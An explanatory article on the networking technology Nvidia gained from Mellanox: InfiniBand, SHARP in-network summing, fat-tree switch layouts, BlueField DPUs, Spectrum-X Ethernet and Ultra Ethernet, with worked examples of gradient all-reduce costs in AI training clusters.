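# Mellanox technology in Nvidia's AI clusters: InfiniBand, Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField DPUs

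## Why clusters need special networks, and how Mellanox came to Nvidia (1999 to 2020)

Mellanox Technologies was an Israeli-American maker of computer networking equipment. Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in AI training, bought it in 2020 for about $6.9 billion. Mellanox's products join many servers into a cluster that can work on one job, and Nvidia still sells their successors. InfiniBand is a network standard that developed in supercomputing. Spectrum-X combines Ethernet switches, adapters (the network cards that connect servers) and software for AI clusters. BlueField is a line of data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor cores. By spring 2026, Nvidia's networking revenue had reached about $15 billion a quarter.

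### The cost of adding up gradients

Training a large AI model takes more arithmetic than one processor can do in a reasonable time. *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a single GPU would need more than three years to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That model is small by current standards, so engineers spread the work over many GPUs.

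The simplest way to do so is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. From that share it computes gradients, which are proposed changes to each parameter. To keep the copies identical, the GPUs add their gradients together in an operation called an all-reduce, and each GPU receives the sum before updating its copy. No GPU can begin the next step without that sum, so one congested link or slow server delays every GPU.

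The amount of data depends on how the GPUs organise the sum. If each of N GPUs sent its gradients, M bytes in all, to every other GPU, it would send (N − 1) × M bytes. The usual method for large messages is a ring. Each GPU cuts its gradients into N chunks and passes one chunk at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds every GPU holds one chunk of the finished sum. The finished chunks then travel round the ring a second time until everyone has all of them. Each GPU sends

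2(N − 1)/N × M bytes,

which comes close to 2M for any large ring, however many GPUs take part.

A model with 70 billion parameters and gradients of 2 bytes each has 140 GB of gradients (M). Suppose it trains on 1,024 GPUs, each with one network port of 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second. In a single ring, each GPU sends about 280 GB, which takes 5.6 seconds. If each GPU sent its full gradients to every other GPU instead, it would take about 48 minutes.

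The GPUs can finish much faster if they sum the gradients inside each server first. With eight GPUs per server, the first stage leaves each GPU with the server's total for one eighth of the gradients, or 17.5 GB. Eight rings then run side by side, each joining one GPU from every server. Each port sends about 35 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds. Finally, the GPUs in each server share the finished pieces with each other. The first and last stages together still move about 245 GB per GPU, but over the much faster links inside the server.

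How much a 5.6- or 0.7-second all-reduce slows training depends on how long the GPUs compute between sums. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. With a batch of 3.2 million tokens (the figure Avesani and colleagues give for GPT-3) and an assumed 400 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, the 1,024 GPUs would compute for about 3.3 seconds per step. A 5.6-second all-reduce after every step would leave them idle most of the time, and a 0.7-second one about 17 percent of the time.

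Real systems overlap part of this transfer with computation. Gradients for the last layers of the model are ready first, so software can start sending them while the GPUs are still working backwards through the earlier layers. Only the part of the transfer that continues after the computation finishes adds to the training time.

The example is also simplified because a 70-billion-parameter model does not fit in one GPU during training. Avesani and colleagues put the total memory needed at four to ten times the size of the model itself, here 560 GB to 1.4 TB. Engineers therefore split the model as well as the data. One method, tensor parallelism, divides each layer among several GPUs, which must exchange partial results in the middle of every layer. In the tutorial's small example, eight GPUs perform an all-reduce of about 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds. By the ring formula, each GPU would send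 about 59 GB per second, which is more than a 400-gigabit port can carry.

That is why AI clusters have two kinds of network. The scale-up network joins the GPUs inside one server or rack with very fast links and carries the constant traffic of tensor parallelism. Nvidia's scale-up network is NVLink, which did not come from Mellanox. The scale-out network joins the servers or racks and carries less frequent exchanges, such as the gradient sums between servers. InfiniBand and Ethernet are the competing options for the scale-out network.

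The scale-out network needs low latency as well as high bandwidth. A ring of 1,024 GPUs needs 2,046 consecutive rounds, each of which begins with a small fixed delay. These delays add little to the time needed to exchange large gradients, but they account for most of the time when messages are small. Communication software then often switches to a tree pattern, which needs only about 20 rounds but loads some links more than others.

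### How InfiniBand moves data

On an ordinary network, a program sends data by handing it to the operating system, whose TCP/IP software copies it between buffers and keeps track of what has arrived. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this work can become the bottleneck. An ordinary Ethernet switch also drops packets when too much traffic heads for one port and fills its buffer. When confirmations don't arrive, TCP at the sending end sends the packets again and slows down. Someone loading a web page will rarely notice the delay, but in an all-reduce a thousand GPUs may be waiting for the missing packet.

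InfiniBand avoids the software path with remote direct memory access (RDMA), by which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving its main processor in each transfer. A transfer goes roughly like this:

1. Each program registers a region of memory with its adapter and receives a key for it. The receiving program gives its address and key to the sender.
2. Each side creates a queue pair, which consists of a send queue and a receive queue, and the two sides connect their pairs.
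3. The sending program puts a short request in its send queue, with the amount of data, the local address, the remote address and the key.
4. The adapter fetches the data, cuts it into packets of up to 4 KB and transmits them. The adapter at the other end checks the key and writes the data straight into place.
5. When the confirmation comes back, the first adapter reports to its program that the transfer is complete.

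With an Nvidia feature called GPUDirect RDMA, the addresses can lie in GPU memory, so gradients skip the main memory of both servers.

InfiniBand prevents buffers from overflowing. The receiving end of every link reports its free buffer space to the sending end in units called credits. The sender uses up credits as it transmits and stops when it has none left, until the receiver clears some space and grants more. A switch therefore never has to drop a packet because of congestion, though adapters still resend packets damaged by errors on the line. However, congestion can spread backwards. If one port stalls, the buffers behind it fill, and packets bound for other destinations may get stuck in the same queue.

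A central program called the subnet manager, which runs on a server or a switch, sets the routes. It maps the network, gives every port an address, works out the paths and loads a forwarding table into each switch. If a cable fails, it calculates new tables. In networks that never drop packets, a circle of full buffers can form in which none can empty until the next one does, and traffic stops. The subnet manager can choose routes that prevent this. Ordinary Ethernet has no central planner, so its switches learn addresses from passing traffic or exchange routing information with each other.

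Ethernet could also support RDMA and lossless delivery, and a method called RoCE had already brought RDMA to it before Nvidia bought Mellanox. The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), the decision that cleared the merger in the EU, treats how far Ethernet still lagged behind InfiniBand as a central question. Nvidia argued that the two were similar on every relevant measure, which would have made Mellanox a modest player in a large market. Intel, which competed with Mellanox and was developing a GPU to compete with Nvidia's, told the Commission that InfiniBand had much lower latency (the delay before a packet arrives), higher throughput and no dropped packets.

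Customers mostly agreed with Intel. All the server makers that gave a view, and most of the end customers, had workloads for which they would consider only a high-performance fabric, the Commission's term for InfiniBand and its close rivals. These workloads included AI training across hundreds or thousands of machines. Most competitors and end customers did not expect Ethernet to catch up within two or three years.

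But the main gap they described was in latency. Ethernet adapters had already matched the 200 gigabits per second of Mellanox's fastest InfiniBand. As the ring example suggests, summing the gradients of a very large model depends more on bandwidth than on latency, so the latency gap probably mattered less for that job than for scientific simulations that exchange many small messages.

### Mellanox and InfiniBand before 2019

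InfiniBand began in 1999 as a merger of two competing designs for connecting servers and devices. Intel led the group behind one, and Compaq, IBM and Hewlett-Packard backed the other. They intended the new standard to replace the PCI bus inside computers, Ethernet in the machine room and Fibre Channel in storage. In May 1999, Eyal Waldman and several colleagues, including former Intel executives, founded Mellanox in Yokneam Illit, in northern Israel. By 2001 the company was shipping 10-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand products.

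InfiniBand's large backers lost interest after the dot-com crash. Intel gave up its plans for InfiniBand chips and turned to PCI Express, and Microsoft went back to Ethernet. Demand from supercomputing centres kept the standard in use. In 2003 Virginia Tech used it for System X, by one estimate the third-largest computer in the world at the time. By 2009 InfiniBand connected 181 of the 500 supercomputers on the Top500 list, and in 2014 it was the most common network there. By June 2016 Ethernet was ahead again, with 218 systems to InfiniBand's 205.

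Meanwhile, the number of InfiniBand suppliers shrank. In 2011 Mellanox bought Voltaire, the other leading InfiniBand company, for about $218 million. In 2012 QLogic sold its InfiniBand business to Intel, which used the technology as a starting point for its own network, Omni-Path. Intel began delivering Omni-Path in early 2016, at 100 gigabits per second.

Omni-Path won customers but never overtook InfiniBand. The European Commission put Mellanox's share of high-performance fabrics at 60 to 70 percent in each year from 2016 to 2018, and Intel's at 20 to 30 percent. Nobody could supply sales figures, so these shares count newly installed Top500 systems, excluding those with Ethernet. Intel cancelled the 200-gigabit version of Omni-Path in July 2019 and spun the business off as Cornelis Networks in September 2020. Several competitors cited Omni-Path's failure to the Commission as evidence that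 the market was hard to enter. They thought a new rival to InfiniBand would need at least three years.

In 2018, Mellanox had 60 to 70 percent of the market, by value, for Ethernet adapters of 25 gigabits per second or more, but less than 5 percent of the market for Ethernet switches.

### The purchase

Xilinx made the first approach to Mellanox and became one of three finalists in the auction, alongside Intel and Nvidia, according to *The Gap Between Nvidia and Intel's Mellanox Bid* (Hazani, 2019). Globes' *Seven cos in bidding war pushed up Mellanox's price*, an April 2019 article on Mellanox's filing to its shareholders, describes each round of bidding, but the filing identifies Nvidia's rivals only by letter. "Party A" suggested $102 a share in August or September 2018, about a third above the market price.

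Nvidia first bid $105 a share in November 2018. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, later said the deal began at a breakfast with Waldman in Dallas on 18 November. In *Letter From Jensen* (Huang, 2020), he recalled promising that Nvidia would be "the final and highest bidder". According to the filing, the two men had been talking since October.

By late February 2019 Nvidia was offering $115 a share. Waldman went back and forth between the bidders in early March, and Xilinx offered $121 and Intel $122.50. Nvidia then bid $125, on condition that Mellanox begin exclusive talks the same day, and won. Dobush (2019), in *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*, put the premium at 14 percent over the last closing price, but by then months of takeover rumours had lifted the shares. Nvidia paid roughly 60 percent more than the share price before the first approach.

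Nvidia announced on 11 March 2019 that it would buy Mellanox for $6.9 billion. It hoped to close the deal by the end of the year, but China approved the merger only in April 2020, with conditions, and the companies completed it on 27 April. Histories that date the purchase to 2019 use the year of the announcement. Latham & Watkins (2020), Mellanox's law firm, rounded the value to $7 billion.

Nvidia paid about five times Mellanox's 2019 revenue of $1.33 billion. In December 2018, Mellanox had shown bidders a forecast of $2 billion in revenue for 2022, Hazani reported. That was steady growth for a supplier to supercomputers and cloud companies, with no sign of the AI boom that followed.

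Nvidia gave mainly technical reasons for the deal. On the investor call (NVIDIA, 2019), Huang argued that ordinary processors were improving more slowly just as AI and data analysis were outgrowing any single computer. He expected such jobs to need tens of thousands of servers working together as a "datacenter-scale compute engine", and some of the computation to move into the network. He called NVLink and Mellanox's technology complementary because NVLink connected processors within a system and Mellanox connected the systems. All of Nvidia's DGX servers already contained Mellanox parts. Waldman expected the combined company to integrate the network and the GPU more closely than two separate companies could.

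In his letter on the deal's closing, Huang also argued from Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. Suppose a job spends 90 seconds computing and 10 seconds moving data. GPUs that compute ten times as fast cut the total to 19 seconds, more than half of it spent moving data. By this reasoning, each faster generation of GPUs makes the network more important, unless the network speeds up as well.

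A few weeks later, on NVIDIA's *Q1 2021 Earnings Call* (for the quarter that ended in April 2020), Huang said that the unit of computing had been the single server and would now be the entire data centre. NVIDIA put the same phrase on a slide for his 2021 keynote.

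## InfiniBand and DPUs in large GPU clusters (from 2020)

When Nvidia completed the purchase in April 2020, Mellanox already sold the main parts of a cluster network: ConnectX adapters, Quantum InfiniBand switches and BlueField DPUs. Nvidia has since raised the speed of an InfiniBand port from 200 to 800 gigabits per second and the number of ports on a standard switch from 40 to 144. The port count matters as much as the speed because it limits how many GPUs a simple network can connect.

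### From one GPU to another

Once the 1,024 GPUs in the earlier example have computed their gradients, the training program calls NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, to run an all-reduce. NCCL lays out a ring or a tree based on which GPUs share a server and which adapter is closest to each GPU. The GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink. A chunk of the result then crosses the InfiniBand network by GPUDirect RDMA. The ConnectX adapter reads it from GPU memory over PCIe, the bus that connects the parts of a server, and the adapter at the other end writes it into the next GPU's memory.

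The first Quantum switch a packet reaches usually has several equally short paths to the destination. With adaptive routing, the switch picks an output port with little traffic waiting. This matters because training produces a small number of very large transfers, and fixed routes can send two of them over the same link while a parallel link is idle. But packets that take different paths may arrive out of order, so the adapter must be able to put each one in its proper place.

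GPUs still handle some of the communication. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that up to 20 of the processor blocks on each GPU handled communication during training instead of the model's own arithmetic. These blocks filled the adapters' queues, forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, and added up results. PCIe can also become a bottleneck when the adapter and the main processor need to access GPU memory at the same time.

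### Summing in the switches

In a ring, each GPU sends almost 2M bytes to sum M bytes of gradients. SHARP, a Mellanox technology that predates the purchase, adds the gradients in the switches instead. Software selects a tree of switches, and each GPU sends its gradients once, to the nearest switch in the tree. That switch adds up everything it receives from below and sends only the total upwards. The switch at the top completes the sum and sends it back down, and the switches below copy it to every GPU. Each GPU therefore sends M bytes and receives M bytes.

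In the earlier example, each port would send 17.5 GB instead of 35 GB, so the exchange between servers would ideally take 0.35 seconds instead of 0.7. With 3.3 seconds of computing per step, the GPUs would be idle about 10 percent of the time instead of 17 percent, and each step would be about 9 percent shorter. The speedup is even greater for small messages, because they pass through a few levels of switches instead of going around an entire ring.

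Most published measurements come from Nvidia or companies that sell access to its equipment. Lambda, an American cloud company, advertises that SHARP doubles all-reduce bandwidth, but its own tests, with 128 MB messages on 16 to 1,536 GPUs, showed gains of 45 to 63 percent. Nvidia cites a Microsoft engineer's result of nearly ten times lower all-reduce latency on Azure, and an Ohio State University team's result of five times higher all-reduce performance on the Frontera supercomputer.

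Gains for whole training runs are much smaller. In 2021 Nvidia doubled its all-reduce bandwidth with SHARP and trained the language model BERT 17 percent faster. If nothing else changed, the GPUs must have spent about 29 percent of the original time waiting for the all-reduce. Nvidia also reports gains of 10 to 20 percent at a large, unnamed service provider.

These figures fit a model in *In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026), in which summing data in the switches cuts an 8-gigabyte all-reduce from 352 to 151 milliseconds. But if GPUs spend 20 percent of each step waiting for the network, the overall gain is only about 11 percent. That may still be worthwhile, since the network typically costs less than a fifth of the whole system.

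Hoefler and colleagues also describe several obstacles:

- **Small number formats.** AI engineers increasingly use numbers of 8 or even 4 bits. A signed 4-bit integer covers only −8 to 7, so 5 plus 5 is already too large. GPUs keep running totals in wider registers, but a switch would have to send the wider totals on to the next switch. Doubling the width of the numbers cancels the saving.
- **All-to-all exchanges.** In these, each GPU sends different data to every other GPU, and there is nothing to add up. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, depend on such exchanges.
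- **Encryption.** A switch generally has to read the numbers to add them, so customers would have to trust the switches with their keys.
- **Shared clusters.** Each switch has room for a limited number of trees. The second version of SHARP served only one AI job at a time. The third, on Quantum-2 switches, serves several.

They expect the industry to adopt the technique slowly. Many of them work on Ultra Ethernet, an open competitor to InfiniBand, but they also plan to add switch-based summing to that standard, so they have little reason to understate the technique's value. SHARP was already running in many InfiniBand training clusters by 2024, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

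Hoefler and colleagues see the best near-term prospects in small networks with a single switch, where no partial total has to travel further. Nvidia already does this inside its servers. It built SHARP, a Mellanox technique, into the third generation of NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs over NVLink, so SHARP also speeds up Nvidia's scale-up network.

### Fat trees and switch generations

A large cluster needs several levels of switches, usually arranged as a fat tree. In a two-level tree of k-port switches, each switch at the bottom (a leaf) connects half its ports to adapters and half to switches at the top (spines). Each spine has one link to every leaf, so there can be k leaves with k/2 adapters each, or k²/2 endpoints. Each leaf has as much bandwidth upwards as downwards, so in principle every GPU can send at full speed to a GPU anywhere in the cluster. A third level raises the limit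 to k³/4 endpoints.

Quantum-2 switches have 64 ports, so two levels of them can connect 2,048 endpoints and three levels can connect 65,536. The larger network costs more per endpoint. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the two-level network at 96 switches and $9 million, or about $4,400 per endpoint, and the three-level network at 5,120 switches and $491 million, or about $7,500 per endpoint. Its longest routes also pass through five switches instead of three, which adds latency.

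The current generation of switches, Quantum-X800, has 144 ports, so two levels can connect up to 10,368 endpoints (also the figure in NVIDIA's manual) and three levels up to 746,496. In 2020, with 40-port switches, the limits were 800 and 16,000.

| InfiniBand switch | Year introduced | Adapter | Speed per port | Ports | Endpoints on two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Before 2020 | ConnectX-6 | 200 Gb/s | 40 | 800 |
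| Quantum-2 | 2021 | ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | 64 | 2,048 |
| Quantum-X800 | 2024 | ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | 144 | 10,368 |
| Quantum-X Photonics | 2025 (in large-scale use 2026) | ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s | 144 | 10,368 |

The last row lists a version of Quantum-X800 with co-packaged optics. In a conventional switch, electrical signals travel from the chip across the circuit board to transceivers in the front panel, which turn them into light. By Nvidia's figures, the signal loses 22 decibels on the way, so less than 1 percent of its power arrives, and each transceiver needs a processor to correct the degraded signal. Co-packaged optics convert the signals to light right beside the switch chip. This reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, so about 40 percent of the power arrives and the extra processors are unnecessary.

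The manual lists a maximum power of 7.0 kW for the conventional switch and 4.3 kW for the co-packaged one, a saving of 39 percent. Part of the saving comes from direct current and liquid cooling rather than the optics. A conventional model that also runs on direct current needs at most 6.3 kW, and that includes power for eight fans because it is air-cooled, while the liquid-cooled co-packaged switch has two. Nvidia also advertises 3.5 times better power efficiency, which must refer to the optical parts alone.

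The power saving is modest across a whole cluster. In *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, Lambda assumes a slightly larger saving of 3.05 kW per switch. In a cluster with 10,368 GPUs and 216 switches, this frees 658 kW, enough to power 4.5 percent more GPUs, or about 470. Reliability may matter more. Lambda estimates that a data centre with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 plug-in transceivers, each of which can fail and interrupt a training run. The new switches still need lasers, but these sit in 18 replaceable modules on the front.

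In November 2026, Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with these switches. Nvidia and Lambda call it the first large-scale use of the technology for production AI work. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that throughput matched that of conventional optics, while latency was 3.8 percent lower within a rack and 10.1 percent lower across the largest group tested. *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Nvidia's account gave no dates or duration for the tests. Short tests could show the lower latency, but not whether the switches fail less often over years of use.

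Manufacturing may also hold the technology back. In June 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that suppliers would ship 6 to 7 million optical engines (the parts that convert the signals) in 2027, while the market expected 20 to 30 million. The bank blamed slow production growth and low yields, with only 20 to 50 percent of units surviving final assembly, according to 李's *回应SemiAnalysis？英伟达贴出首批CPO交换机部署视频* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

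### Two documented training clusters

Avesani and colleagues observe that companies that train leading models often leave the network and its layout out of their technical reports. DeepSeek, however, has published unusually full accounts of two InfiniBand clusters.

The Fire-Flyer cluster has 10,000 A100 GPUs. Its engineers chose InfiniBand because RDMA over Ethernet (RoCE) was less mature at the time, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). They had about 1,250 GPU servers and nearly 200 storage servers, too many for a single two-level tree of 40-port switches. They linked two complete 800-port trees, each with about 600 GPU servers, instead of adding a third level. This took 122 switches instead of 200 and cut the price of the network by about 40 percent. Two trees of that size need 120 switches, so there can be little bandwidth between them, and a large job runs best inside one tree.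 Each server also gets only about one port, which its eight GPUs have to share.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, connected by NVLink inside each eight-GPU server and by InfiniBand between servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This time every GPU had its own 400-gigabit ConnectX-7 adapter. Each of a server's eight adapters connected to a separate two-level tree of 64-port switches, a layout that could have grown to 16,384 GPUs without a third level. DeepSeek says it stopped at just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

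Export rules also narrowed the gap between NVLink and InfiniBand bandwidth. To comply, Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB per second on the H100 to 400 GB per second on the H800, its version for the Chinese market. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism when training on the H800, because it relies on constant traffic inside the server. In practice, each GPU could send about 160 GB per second over NVLink and 40 GB per second over InfiniBand.

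DeepSeek's engineers designed DeepSeek-V3 around that gap. It is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of 256 specialised sub-networks. In the company's example, those eight sub-networks sit in eight servers, so a token might cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs inside. This at least halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic. SHARP could not have achieved this, because the exchange is all-to-all.

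Nvidia also publishes reference designs that customers can copy. Its current design for DGX B300 servers, the DGX SuperPOD, uses Quantum-X800 for traffic between GPUs, according to the wiki page *NVIDIA Quantum-X800 InfiniBand*. InfiniBand also remains Nvidia's choice for scientific computing. In November 2026, Nvidia announced a rack with 192 Vera processors and no GPUs for climate and molecular simulations, which uses Quantum-X800 and SHARP.

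### What BlueField does

A BlueField DPU combines a ConnectX-type network adapter with general-purpose processor cores, its own memory and its own operating system. Its development goes back to EZchip, a maker of programmable network processors. In 2014 EZchip bought Tilera, which made many-core processors and intelligent network cards. Mellanox completed its $811 million purchase of EZchip in February 2016 and announced the first BlueField that year.

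The main use is in the cloud. A cloud company may rent out a whole GPU server and let the customer install any software on it, including the operating system. The company then can't rely on the server's main processor to enforce its rules, but it can run its own software on the DPU, through which the server's traffic passes. There the software can:

- block traffic to and from other customers' servers;
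- encrypt data as it leaves and decrypt it as it arrives;
- present remote storage to the server as if it were a local disk;
- monitor, reinstall or disconnect the server, even if its operating system has crashed or an attacker has taken it over.

The DPU also takes this work off the main processor, which leaves more of the server for the customer.

BlueField-2, which came out in 2021, has eight Arm cores and handles 200 gigabits per second. BlueField-3 has 16 cores and handles 400 gigabits. Nvidia announced BlueField-4 in 2021 and planned to release it in 2024, but did not present the finished design until late 2025. It has 64 cores and handles 800 gigabits.

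A plain ConnectX adapter carries out RDMA in hardware and doesn't run a separate operating system. Nvidia calls its recent adapters for traffic between GPUs, such as ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, "SuperNICs" (NIC stands for network interface card). It has also sold a version of BlueField-3 as a SuperNIC for Ethernet clusters.

DPUs have not been central to training itself. DeepSeek used ConnectX-7 adapters for GPU-to-GPU traffic and a separate Ethernet card for storage. NVIDIA lists ConnectX adapters, switches, cables and transceivers as the parts of its Quantum-X800 platform, but not BlueField. In its DGX B200 servers, ConnectX adapters connect the GPUs to each other, and BlueField-3 cards handle storage and management. A company that trains models on its own cluster needs a DPU less than a cloud provider, which has to keep its customers separate from each other.

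That could change if network cards take over more of the communication work. In a ring, an ordinary adapter writes each arriving chunk to memory and reads it back to send it on. Hoefler and colleagues propose adapters that forward the data directly, which would reduce the load on memory. DeepSeek has asked for a dedicated communication processor to free the GPU blocks that now do this work. Either device could be a DPU, but a SuperNIC with a few more fixed functions might also be enough.

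Nvidia has put more emphasis on storage. At the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025, NVIDIA's *Accelerated Computing, Networking Drive Supercomputing in Age of AI* presented BlueField-4 as a basis for new storage systems. In January 2026 the company announced a storage system for inference, the running of trained models. A model keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. With long conversations and many users, these caches outgrow GPU memory. In Nvidia's system, BlueField-4 manages shared flash storage for the caches, so GPUs in different servers can fetch a cache instead of recomputing it.

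## The turn to Ethernet: Spectrum-X and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (from 2023)

In 2019, most buyers did not expect Ethernet to catch up with InfiniBand soon. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the largest AI data centres ran on Ethernet. Vaidya works for Broadcom, which sells Ethernet switch chips, but OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI have all trained models on very large Ethernet clusters, and Nvidia now sells Ethernet equipment for such clusters.

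Buyers had several reasons to want Ethernet. Many companies make Ethernet switches and chips, while InfiniBand comes almost entirely from Nvidia. InfiniBand also serves a narrower market and costs more, according to *NET4EXA* (Martinelli, Ammendola and colleagues, 2026), an account of a European supercomputer network. Data centre staff already know how to run Ethernet and have tools for it. They also use it for storage and external connections, so a company that uses Ethernet for training can run one kind of network throughout.

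### Why ordinary RoCE struggled

RoCE carries InfiniBand's transport protocol in Ethernet packets, so programs can use RDMA over either network. But the protocol is designed for packets that arrive in order and without losses. If a packet is lost, the sender typically resends it and everything after it. Ordinary Ethernet switches drop packets when their buffers fill, so RoCE needs the network to help prevent losses.

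Priority flow control (PFC) provides that help. When a switch's buffer is nearly full, the switch signals its neighbour to pause. The neighbour's buffer then fills, and it pauses its neighbours in turn. One slow receiver can therefore hold up traffic to other destinations, much as a stalled port can in InfiniBand.

Ethernet switches keep packets in order by sending all the packets of one flow along the same path. They put each packet's addresses and port numbers through a formula, called a hash, and use the result to pick one of several equally short paths. The load evens out across thousands of small flows, but AI training produces only a few large ones, which can be assigned to the same path.

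Suppose two GPUs under the same leaf switch each send 50 GB per second to other racks, and each uplink can carry 50 GB per second. If the hash picks the same uplink for both, each flow gets 25 GB per second while another uplink is idle. In the earlier example each port had 35 GB to send, so the transfer now takes 1.4 seconds instead of 0.7. All 1,024 GPUs wait for it, so each training step takes 4.7 seconds instead of 4.0.

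Such collisions are almost certain in a busy network. If 32 GPUs each send one flow over 32 uplinks, the chance that a random hash gives every flow its own uplink is about one in 5.6 trillion. Usually the busiest uplink gets three or four flows. Engineers can split each transfer over several connections so the hash has more flows to spread. Tuning has made RoCE work in many large clusters, but it takes effort and gets harder as clusters grow.

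### How Spectrum-X works

Nvidia launched Spectrum-X in 2023. Its engineers describe a recent version in Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*. Each ConnectX-8 adapter has four 200-gigabit ports, and each port leads to a separate network, or plane. A transfer goes like this:

1. The sending adapter picks a plane for each packet. For every destination, it keeps a separate estimate of how fast each plane can take data. It rules out congested planes and uses the one with the shortest queue.
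2. Each switch sends each packet to one of the output ports with the shortest queues, as in InfiniBand's adaptive routing.
3. The receiving adapter writes each packet straight to its proper place in memory and hides any disorder from the program.
4. The adapters send small probes to measure the round-trip time, and switches mark packets when queues grow too long for rerouting to fix. Both signals tell senders to slow down.
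5. PFC stays on to prevent losses if the other steps are too slow.

Switches choose the paths because they can react within a few hundred nanoseconds. In a simulation of a switch with 256 outputs, Khashab and colleagues found that queues grew almost fivefold when the switch reacted after 1 microsecond instead of 0.1. With a delay of 2.5 microseconds, its choices were no better than random.

They also compared Spectrum-X with ordinary RoCE, using standard hashing, on Nvidia's own test clusters:

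| Test | Ordinary RoCE | Spectrum-X |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth between pairs of GPUs, 64 servers all sending | Median 300 Gb/s, some pairs 25 Gb/s | At least 377 Gb/s for 99 percent of pairs |
| 99th-percentile latency at 300 Gb/s | About 13 μs, up to 22 μs | 8–9 μs |
| All-to-all exchange, alone | 43 GB/s | 49.3 GB/s |
| All-to-all exchange beside another job | Below 11 GB/s | Almost no loss |
| DeepSeek-V3 training step, 16 servers alone | 735 ms | 667 ms |
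| The same step beside heavy traffic | 1,180 ms | 668 ms |

On a quiet network, ordinary RoCE made each training step about 10 percent longer. The slowdown was large when other jobs shared the network, which matters most to cloud companies and to laboratories that run many jobs at once.

Nvidia did not include InfiniBand in the comparison. The RoCE baseline was an old design that sends each flow along one path, so the table doesn't show whether Spectrum-X beats newer Ethernet from competitors. The test clusters had at most 1,152 GPUs, and Nvidia simulated anything larger. However, the company says customers have deployed Spectrum-X in tens of clusters with more than a million GPUs in total.

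### Multiplane networks

DeepSeek gave each of a server's eight adapters its own tree of switches. A multiplane network goes further and divides a single adapter's bandwidth among several trees. This greatly increases the number of GPUs that two levels of switches can connect.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies, calculates how many GPUs current Ethernet switches can connect. Each switch can handle 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second. A network of these switches therefore has the same limits as one built from Quantum-2 switches: 2,048 GPUs with two levels of switches and 65,536 with three.

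The same switch can instead provide 512 ports of 100 gigabits per second. Each adapter then splits its 800 gigabits into eight 100-gigabit ports, one for each plane. In each plane, a leaf switch connects to 256 adapters and 256 spine switches. Each spine switch can connect to 512 leaf switches, so a plane can connect up to 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. With four planes, the ports must run at 200 gigabits, and 512 of them require a switch that can handle 102.4 terabits per second. Khashab and colleagues give the same limit for such a network.

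For the same bandwidth, the two-level network needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as a three-level one. If one link between a leaf and a spine fails, a server also loses less of its capacity, 0.4 percent in a 100-gigabit plane compared with 3 percent in a single 800-gigabit network.

Keeping the planes balanced is difficult. If an adapter spreads packets evenly over four planes and one is congested, the whole transfer slows to that plane's speed. Nvidia tested this by removing three quarters of the uplinks from two leaf switches, each in a different plane. When the adapters used one speed estimate for all planes, bandwidth fell from 94.5 to 47.3 GB per second. With a separate estimate for each plane, Spectrum-X maintained 93.7 GB per second on 4 GB messages. Messages below about 4 MB ended before the adapter could detect the imbalance, and some all-to-all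 exchanges lost a quarter of their bandwidth.

Having several planes also helps when a cable between an adapter and its switch fails. In a single-plane network, the failure breaks the RDMA connection. In Nvidia's test, Spectrum-X moved the traffic to the other three planes in less than 3 milliseconds, while a software method took 1.08 seconds. Such failures slowed training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 64 servers by less than 5 percent.

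### Ultra Ethernet

Other companies wanted to fix the same faults with an open standard. AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began talks in early 2022. In July 2023 they announced the Ultra Ethernet Consortium with Arista, Cisco, Eviden and Meta. It had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024. Nvidia was not a founder but joined later. The consortium released version 1.0 of its specification on 11 June 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (2025).

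*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), by Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who wrote the specification, argues that InfiniBand's transport protocol is out of date. Its designers worked more than 25 years ago, when computation was expensive, so they kept the adapter simple by requiring packets to arrive in order. Since then the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of more than 100,000, while bandwidth has grown about a hundredfold. The paper estimates that a designer can now use 1,000 times more computation for every bit moved, which lets an adapter keep track of packets that arrive in any order.

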